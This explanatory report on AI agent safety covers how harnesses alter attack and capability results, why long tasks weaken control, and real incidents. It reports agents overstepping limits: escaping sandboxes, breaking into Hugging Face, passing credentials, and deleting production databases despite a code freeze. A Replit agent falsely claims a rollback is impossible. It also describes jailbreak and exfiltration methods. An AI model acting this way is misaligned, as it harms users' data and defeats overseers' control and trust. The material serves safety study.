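Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in the OpenClaw harness as in Nanobot. The model completed at least 92.9 per cent of its legitimate tasks in every harness, so the lower attack success rate in Nanobot didn't come from a large drop in task completion. Attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded least often in Nanobot, but the model completed only 80.0 per cent of its tasks there, compared with 97.6 per cent in Hermes.

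Recognising an attack often wasn't enough to stop it. In the OpenClaw harness, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2 per cent of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7 per cent, so at least 46.9 per cent of runs included both a warning and a successful attack. In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in the Nanobot harness. Bai and colleagues suggest that the two harnesses present the source of a text and the user's authority differently, but caution that comparing individual runs can't establish the cause.

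Nanobot was safer than OpenClaw with all four of these models, whereas Wei and colleagues found the reverse for Claude. The two teams used different models, attacks and versions of the software, so their results can't be combined to rank the harnesses. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) also found that changing the harness could determine whether the same model caught the same attack, and that each harness did better on some attacks. *Trojan Horse* (2026), by contrast, found that the model mattered more than the harness in its tests on coding agents, mostly determining the outcome.

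A harness can also change how cautious an agent is about legitimate work. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in two harnesses with the same tasks and tools. With Codex, it completed 28.1 per cent of the authorised tasks that looked risky, compared with 36.6 per cent with OpenClaw. Safety on forbidden tasks was almost the same. OpenClaw's instructions push the agent to keep using its tools until the task is finished, which may explain the higher completion rate. DeepSeek's own harness made DeepSeek V4 Pro more cautious. Safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine rose from 83.6 to 94.3 per cent, while completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks fell from 55.9 to 45.6 per cent.

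### Attacking a model alone and inside an agent

Vulnerability can also vary from step to step within a single harness. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentSeer, a tool that breaks an agent's run into individual calls to the model. The paper applies it to a sales assistant made up of six cooperating agents that use GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The assistant's run contained 29 calls.

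The researchers began with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. Another model repeatedly rewrote each request to get around the refusal, and 15 of the 38 then worked on the model alone. The researchers inserted those 15 prompts at each of the 29 steps, where they worked 57 per cent of the time as user messages and 40 per cent of the time as tool results. The success rate ranged from 13 to 87 per cent depending on the step. Since all 15 had worked on the model alone, the agent's context had weakened many of them.

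The researchers repeated the rewriting for 15 requests that had failed on the model alone, this time including the agent's context. The attacks succeeded 46 per cent of the time at steps involving a tool call and 37 per cent of the time at other steps. The paper reports this nine-point difference as a 24 per cent increase, which is the relative figure.

Wicaksono and colleagues call these new successes "agentic-only" vulnerabilities, but there is little evidence that they exist only in the agent. The attacker had five rounds of rewriting instead of four, and a second series of attempts on the model alone might have succeeded too. When the researchers reused successful prompts at the same steps, effectiveness fell by 50 to 80 per cent, so luck probably played a part. A companion paper, also called *Mind the Gap*, adds Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attacks on that model alone succeeded 50 per cent of the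 time, more often than on the first model, but prompts carried over into the agent as user messages worked only 28 per cent of the time. A developer that had tested the models only on their own would have ranked the two in the wrong order for that kind of attack.

### Capability scores

Harnesses also change how capable a model appears. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent in a standard harness and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as meaningful progress between models.

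*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with current models. It tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, in five harnesses. The table shows the share of attempts that passed for some of the models.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
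| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.4% | 35.9% | 36.9% | 37.4% | 41.9% |
| Average of 11 models | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 42.9% |

The averages in the bottom row are nearly equal, yet Muse Wonder Full's score varies by almost 18 points. Koc and colleagues separate these effects by treating each score as a sum:

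score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The interaction is what remains for a particular pairing of model and harness after the first three terms. Across 11 models, differences between models account for 95.7 per cent of the variation, the harness for 0.4 per cent and the interaction for 4.0 per cent. The model's share is so large partly because the comparison includes some weak models. Among the five best models, it falls to 65.6 per cent, while the harness accounts for 16.5 per cent, and the interaction and random noise together account for about 18 per cent.

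The same harness affects different models differently, so no standard correction can predict a model's score in one harness from its score in another. In Claude Code, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 4.0 points above its own. OpenAI's models also made far more tool calls in Claude Code than in other harnesses. But the prompt, tools and runtime all change with the harness, so the comparison can't show which of them caused these differences.

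Some of the differences reflect how agents present the answer more than whether they can do the task. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agents didn't name the required source files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which led the original ranking by a hundredth of a point.

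The size of the effect varies across other benchmarks. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on business operations in five harnesses and found a median gap of 8.6 points between a model's best and worst harness, with a maximum of 15.4. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, the scores of seven of nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across harnesses, and many of the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. *Harness-Bench* (2026) offers mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. Stronger models varied less on one measure of success, but the rate of fully correct results showed no such pattern.

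A developer that tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, could therefore underestimate that ability if it uses a poor harness. Someone else may write a better harness after release, when the developer has already chosen its safeguards.

Koc and colleagues also graded safety, and found that 15.7 per cent of runs failed at least one safety criterion. In one task about freight bills, 214 of 531 answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. The choice of model accounted for 75.5 per cent of the variation in safety failures, and the harness for only 4.7 per cent. Some of the criteria partly measure completeness, since an answer can fail by not mentioning a risk. Most of the tasks were ordinary errands, whereas every case in *HarnessRisk* contains an attack, which may explain why the harness mattered so much more there.

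### Certifying a model or a combination

How often an agent causes a given kind of harm depends on both the model's weights and its harness, the software around the model. A developer that sells a finished product chooses both. It can test them together, improve either one and keep customers from changing the harness. OpenAI's result, if it holds up, shows how much control a developer can gain this way.

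If customers or strangers write the harness, the developer needs R to be low in harnesses it has never seen. Its tests provide only one side of this inequality:

highest R(θ, h) among tested harnesses ≤ highest R(θ, h) among all harnesses

The worst case is at least as bad as the worst test result and may be much worse. Classifiers on the developer's servers work with any harness, but only for a hosted model.

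Better training can lower the right-hand side, but it can't guarantee safety in every harness. The two companies in the earlier example differ only in whether a director must approve payments. If a harness drops the line about the director from its summary, the model receives the same context in both companies, and its two error rates again add up to one, whatever its weights. A certificate for the model alone would therefore need conditions. For example, a developer might certify that its model rarely pays an account found only in an email, provided that the harness passes on the user's full request and labels the email as outside text. A deployer could then check its own harness against those conditions.

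Gringras concludes that testers must evaluate each configuration, as do Bai and colleagues. Such testing takes many runs; Koc and colleagues needed 53,100 to compare 12 models in five harnesses on only 100 tasks. Harnesses also change quickly. Wei and colleagues tested a March 2026 version of OpenClaw, and the ShellBench runs used one from October. A certificate for one configuration might need renewing after each update.

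Tests of the model alone can still help narrow the choice of model. *Trojan Horse* advises agent developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing a harness for its tools. But *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) argues that no single protective harness is likely to offer the best balance of safety and usefulness for every model and type of work. A deployer that keeps its harness but switches to another developer's model needs to test the new combination.

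## Why long tasks weaken control

Paying one invoice takes the office agent a handful of steps, while closing the company's accounts for the year might take a thousand. A combination of model and harness that passes tests on short jobs can still fail on long ones, and the developer doesn't choose which jobs the employee gives the agent.

### How long the tasks are now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a given chance of success. The curve has roughly this form:

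P(success) = σ( k · log(h / t) )

Here t is the time an expert takes to do the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As before, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

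When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a four-month doubling time for the length of tasks that leading models can complete. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

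Figures from everyday work are much lower. OpenAI published new internal data in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks and real work by the models' horizon, the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation from METR's data gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

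Some of this gap comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work is messier. In an addendum, Naam takes up the objection that impossible tasks also matter. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can have an 80 per cent horizon.

The benchmark figures are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending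 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The number of steps an agent takes matters more for control than whether it finishes the task. Agents failed at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, but they still took actions while attempting them.

### Repeated chances

A one-in-a-thousand risk per invoice became a 63 per cent risk over a thousand invoices. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single task. If each step has a probability p of a harmful act, and the steps are independent, then all n steps are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful act is

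1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of harm per step (p) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A task ten times as long carries the same risk only if p is about a tenth as large. If the number of steps grows in proportion to task length, and task length doubles every four months, the developer has to halve p every four months to keep the risk per task constant.

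The steps in a long task aren't independent, because they share the same weights and much of the same context. Outcomes can depend strongly on the task. In METR's tests on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied from run to run only on the rest.

Harmful acts may cluster in the same way. Suppose that p is zero in 99 tasks out of 100 and 10 per cent in the remaining one. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but only about 1 per cent of thousand-step tasks contain a harmful act, compared with 63 per cent if every step carried the same independent risk. The agent commits about a hundred harmful acts in each task where p is 10 per cent, so the total harm is unchanged. A tester who tries 50 tasks would probably see no harmful acts.

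The risk can also be higher than the simple formula gives if p rises during the task. Suppose p climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent over a thousand steps. The chance of at least one harmful act is then about 95 per cent, but someone who measured p only on the first steps would predict 63 per cent.

Mistaken caution also compounds. In the runs that Li and Zhao describe, refusals led to timeouts. An agent has fewer chances to do harm when its run ends early, but it also leaves the employee's work unfinished.

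### Persistence

Long tasks run into obstacles, such as a missing file, a broken tool or a permission that nobody granted. People value agents that look for another way, and training rewards this behavior. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. During training, an agent had to save a post on a practice social media site with an "updated time" of a particular moment in April 2025, but the site's interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser ran with administrator privileges. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time.

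The agent received a positive reward, so the developer's own updates to the weights made similar behaviour more likely in later versions of the model. OpenAI later found that such probing had increased during one of the training runs for the research model that drove the break-in.

OpenAI's best figures on persistence come from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Agents taking the test before and during the break-in had improvised a message board on a shared server. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198, or 22 per cent, had not been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

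OpenAI also compared agents at different levels of reasoning effort, which is how much text a model may generate while working on a problem. The longer OpenAI let a model work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

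These figures don't separate the effect of persistence from the effect of having more chances. An agent with a solvable task can finish and stop, while an agent with an impossible one may work until its allowance runs out, so it has many more steps in which to find the board. Some of the allowances were also far larger than those in OpenAI's products. Most of the agents OpenAI was testing at the time never found the board, according to the blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

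Still, deployers often create impossible tasks by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files but blocked the agent's internet access. The agent tried and failed to get out through a package server. The employee's request to pay the printing firm is also impossible if the company's bank accepts only listed payees and nobody has added the firm. A good agent would report this, but a persistent one might look for a login that can edit the list.

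### Drift

Agents can also move away from their instructions without meeting any obstacle, which researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt, then exposed them to competing goals or had them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to the first. They compared the agents' later behaviour with a neutral baseline, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

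All the agents tended to drift more from their goal when the task required them to adapt over a long period and something in the environment worked against that goal. Arike and colleagues also varied the set-up to look for causes, and found evidence that models increasingly match patterns as the context grows. An office agent's standing instructions might say to check every new supplier with the director. After 200 routine payments to known suppliers, the context contains one line about checking and 200 examples of paying without asking, so an agent that continues the pattern will pay a new supplier without checking.

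Newer models do better on the original kind of test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when they started with the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

Many harnesses make that situation likely. A deployer may use a cheap model for routine steps and pass the record to a stronger one for the difficult parts, or switch to a new model halfway through a project. The stronger model's weights may be as resistant to drift as its developer's tests indicated, but its context contains another model's mistakes. *Inherited Goal Drift* also reports that how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy poorly predicts how well it resists drift, so developers can't assume that instruction-hierarchy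 training also prevents drift.

Summaries can drop an instruction. Suppose the harness summarises the context ten times during a task, and each summary has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the employee's instruction "don't pay anything over €1,000 without asking me". The chance that the instruction survives all ten summaries is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The harness can restore the system prompt word for word after each summary, but it may not detect and restore a limit that the employee mentioned in passing.

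Both papers point out that resistance to drift would make a model with a harmful or deceptive aim more dangerous, because the model could pursue that aim consistently through a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* argues that agents' inability to do so currently reduces the risk.

### Harm made of harmless steps

The repeated-chances formula assumes that harm comes from a particular step, so if p is zero at every step, it gives zero however long the task is. But in the theft of payment records through an invoice email, the harm came from the combination of four tool calls, each of which was routine in some other setting.

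Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the steps can run on different models. In their set-up, an attacker breaks a harmful job into parts, then gives the difficult but innocent parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that doesn't. To produce a hacking script, for example, the attacker might have the strong model write complicated but ordinary networking code and have the weak one adapt it.

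Jones and colleagues used such combinations to produce vulnerable code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, and succeeded much more often than with either model alone. A developer that tests only its own strong model would miss this, because that model never has to produce anything malicious. Training it to refuse the innocent parts would turn away honest customers, as with the phishing email, and an uncensored open-weight model can supply the malicious parts.

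The 2024 experiments involved text and images, and a person wanted the harmful result. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign divided their work in much the same way but gave the pieces to a single model running as an agent. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents did the combining themselves. In one case, an agent used a public web-testing service to build a long web address containing a small program, then had a public screenshot service open the address. The program fetched data and displayed it on the page, and the agent read the data from the screenshot. Both services worked as their owners had designed them to. The agent had received its credentials from another agent through the message board.

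OpenAI concludes that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into routes that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately. Limiting each agent may therefore not be enough for a company with several office agents. If one agent can read the payment records, another can email outsiders, and both can write to a shared folder, together they can send the records out.

### What happens to human review

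An employee can read all four steps of an invoice payment before approving it. But if a task has a thousand steps and each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all takes about five and a half hours, which may be longer than the agent took to do the work. Checking a random 5 per cent of the steps is quicker, but the sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including a given harmful step. If two steps are harmful only in combination, the sample includes both in about one of every 400 tasks.

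Groups of agents make this harder. The agents on OpenAI's improvised message board produced more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At 20 seconds each, one person would need almost ten working weeks to read them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied the agents' actions afterward for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had a total of six days at OpenAI to do so.

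Reviewers can instead check only the finished result. This works best when the result can be tested, for instance by checking whether a program runs. But it doesn't show what the agent did to produce the result, such as whether it opened every mailbox in the company. Some results are also hard to judge. For its November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The staff had the expertise to reject that work, but an employee who asks an agent for a tax plan may lack the expertise to judge it.

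A company also cannot rely on agents to ask for help at the right moment. Axios reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Those agents were running without OpenAI's production safeguards, so agents in ordinary products may do better.

### When more steps help

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to notice and repair its mistakes. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent can't finish such a task without recovering from its own errors.

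To finish a long task, an agent must either make very few mistakes or correct nearly all of them. As a rough illustration, suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. To succeed half the time, an agent can leave an error uncorrected on no more than about one step in 1,440. Rising time horizons are therefore evidence that agents make fewer mistakes, correct a larger share of them, or both.

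The same reasoning can apply to harm. If the agent notices and reverses a share q of its harmful acts before they do damage, the chance of lasting harm becomes

1 − (1 − p(1 − q))ⁿ

With p at 0.1 per cent and q at 90 per cent, a thousand-step task carries a risk of 9.5 per cent instead of 63 per cent. That is the same risk as a hundred-step task without correction. A developer could therefore make long tasks safer by training agents to check their work, even if it couldn't reduce p any further. Plaut's agents, for example, learned in training to confirm a drug dose before acting.

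But q is zero for anything the agent can't undo, such as an email to an outsider, and it may be close to zero for a payment to account C. The agent also has to recognise a mistake before it can correct it. A program that crashes produces an error message, but an agent that opens a mailbox the employee never meant to share usually gets no warning. Agents will therefore probably get better at correcting failed work before they get better at correcting breaches of their granted authority.

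An agent that recovers from errors by trying another route when the first one fails can use the same skill to get around a limit. According to Axios, one of the agents inside Hugging Face's systems decided against deleting or rebooting anything because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the access it had gained by breaking in.

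## Incidents with deployed agents

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, the agents in the best-documented incidents from ordinary use already had access, because their users had given them a login or left one where the agents could find it. These incidents also involved no attacker, unlike EchoLeak. In each case, someone asked for routine work, and the agent deleted a live database while doing it.

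For four such cases between July 2025 and July 2026, the reports originate with the people affected. They are detailed enough to trace each case from the instruction, through the model's decision, the harness and the permissions, to the recovery.

### Replit's shared database

Replit lets people build apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app this way when the agent deleted data from the production database, the one a live app uses. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes, and when some database queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands.

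The freeze existed only as text in the context. The harness didn't enforce it by limiting tool calls, so the freeze depended on the model following it. The permissions didn't help, because Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. SaaStr accepts some of the blame for not suspecting this.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. But the rollback worked, according to posts by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. A user who trusted the agent would have given up on recoverable data. According to heise online, the app was a demo, though it held real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

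Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Within days the company began separating development and production databases automatically. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent reads production data through a read-only copy, so it can't delete anything through that copy even if it ignores a freeze.

### A forgotten file at DataTalks.Club

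In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the blog alexeyondata, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes losing a production database while he was watching. On 26 February 2026 he was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, for which Anthropic had made both the model and the harness. He put the site on the same set-up as DataTalks.Club, a platform that held two and a half years of students' coursework. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but he rejected the advice to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

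Claude Code was using Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a record of them in a "state file". That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began creating duplicates of everything. Grigorev noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. He also fetched the old state file so that the agent could compare the two lists.

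The agent replaced the current file with the old one. It then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually. Grigorev found that logical and let it go ahead. The old file listed the real platform, so the command deleted the platform, its database and the automatic snapshots.

Fortune (2026) describes the root cause as a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing file had been restored by the time of the deletion, and restoring it added the real platform to the list of things to destroy.

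An approval step might not have prevented the deletion, since Grigorev had read the agent's plan and found it reasonable. He needed to see what the command would delete. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that his console didn't show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev, who calls the incident "my fault", now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

### PocketOS and the stray token

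On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. Anthropic trained the agent's model, Claude Opus 4.6; Cursor made the harness; and Railway hosted the database. Some later reports confuse these companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, which was a separate company.

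In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system. It ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

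When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to an accusation. AISI also found that models describe their own conduct unreliably.

In its reply, the agent quoted one of its standing instructions, which forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of program code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover a request to a hosting company. Most programmers would have understood its purpose. The agent applied the rule to the deletion only in its reply, after the disk was gone.

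Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", meaning it has unrestricted access. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, for one workspace or for one project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make clear which to pick, and that PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind.

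Both may be partly right. Railway limits where these narrower tokens can be used, but not which operations they can perform there. A token for managing the live service's domains would have needed access to the live project, and Abdelwahab doesn't claim that such a token couldn't have deleted the disk there.

Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. The backups seemed to have gone too, and Crane restored a copy that was three months old. That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced in a post, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that Railway had recovered the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API.

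### A comparison that emptied a live database

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's website database in about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer had been reworking some pages of a personal project, and had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own.

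The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of a database, and ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties a "shadow" database and rebuilds one version in it. The agent had supplied the address of the live database as the shadow, so the reset affected all 22 tables. It erased user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, and it removed two tables entirely because Prisma was working from outdated files that didn't include them.

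A safeguard that checked only the command's name would probably have allowed it, since the danger was in one of the arguments. Afterwards, this agent behaved better than Replit's. It stopped, checked for damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill the site.

This case rests on one Reddit post about a personal project, which is weaker evidence than the other cases have, but the same kind of accident has happened elsewhere. Prisma describes a request to change a single field that ended with 87 tables deleted because a settings file pointed to production. The company says its warnings often fail because, when one stops an automated run, the error message includes the option that overrides it, which shows the agent how to get past the protection.

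### The television series that no agent deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported a similar loss at the television production company Mastiff. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and the agent deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

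The claim that an AI agent had deleted a season of a reality TV show spread quickly. Gil's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (2026) attributed it to unnamed sources, and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) posed it as a question. The headline of Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) stated it as fact, although TV4 had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and knew nothing about an AI.

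Five days after the first reports, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found that the show was deleted through human error, a backup had failed, and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived. TV4 may have reasons to prefer this account, but its programme director gave it under her own name, while the story about the agent has no named source.

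People were deleting databases and losing backups long before they had agents. Showing that agents make such losses more common would require comparing how often they happen with and without agents for the same amount of work.

### Changes that would have been enough

In each of the four real cases, one change outside the model would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse, and so would one better choice by the model.

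| Case | Change outside the model | Who could have made it | Safer choice by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate databases for testing and live use | Replit | Obey the freeze |
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection on the database | Grigorev | List what the command would delete |
| PocketOS | A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Railway | Ask before deleting the volume |
| Opus 5 | A database login that can't alter live tables | The developer | Use an empty database for the comparison |

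Two of the outside changes were already available. Amazon offered deletion protection, and Railway had the delay on its website. Deletion protection is the weaker of the two. Grigorev points out that anyone with the right access can switch it off with a command, so an agent with a full login could remove it and then delete the database. Railway's delay doesn't depend on the model leaving it on, and it works equally well against a careless person or a faulty script.

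These cases can't show that permissions matter more than training, because every published deletion involves both permissions that were too loose and a model that made a bad choice. Nobody writes a post when an agent's login doesn't allow deletion and it gets an error message, or when a model stops and asks first.

Anthropic could have trained Claude to ask for confirmation more often, which would have lowered the risk for all its customers, but it couldn't see that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file or that Railway's API deleted data immediately. PocketOS could have stored the token elsewhere, but by Crane's account it didn't know what the token could do.

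### What the collections count

Single cases can't show how common such failures are, and several groups have tried to count them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system acted against its user's wishes or hid what it was doing. The study, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), began with 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored those from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept the 895 that scored 5 or higher. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

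Most of these incidents are modest. About three-quarters scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that one, a human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh. The agent's owner later released its system prompt, which hadn't explicitly told it to do anything like this.

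The scoring is reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But the reviewers, like the model, had only the posts to judge from, and a convincing screenshot can be fake. The instructions also told the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so an accident like the one with Prisma might not count.

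The number people quote most is the growth, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To see what it means, let N be the number of tasks that agents carry out in a month, p the share of tasks that end in an incident, and r the share of incidents that somebody posts and the search finds. Then

count = N × p × r

Posts on the subject grew 1.7-fold over the same period. If r grew by that factor, N × p grew about 2.9-fold. If people were also giving agents 2.9 times as many tasks by the end, p didn't change. N can't be measured from posts on X, so the increase may mean that agents behaved worse, more people used them, or both.

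Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but it too doesn't report how many tasks went well. Cyera sells data security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered a much bigger collection of 9,001 incidents since 2016, involving AI systems of every kind, from three public databases. The incidents include a chatbot telling a student to die and changes to Google's search that cut traffic to Turkish news sites. The researchers compared the incidents with companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to see whether the companies had warned investors about such risks.

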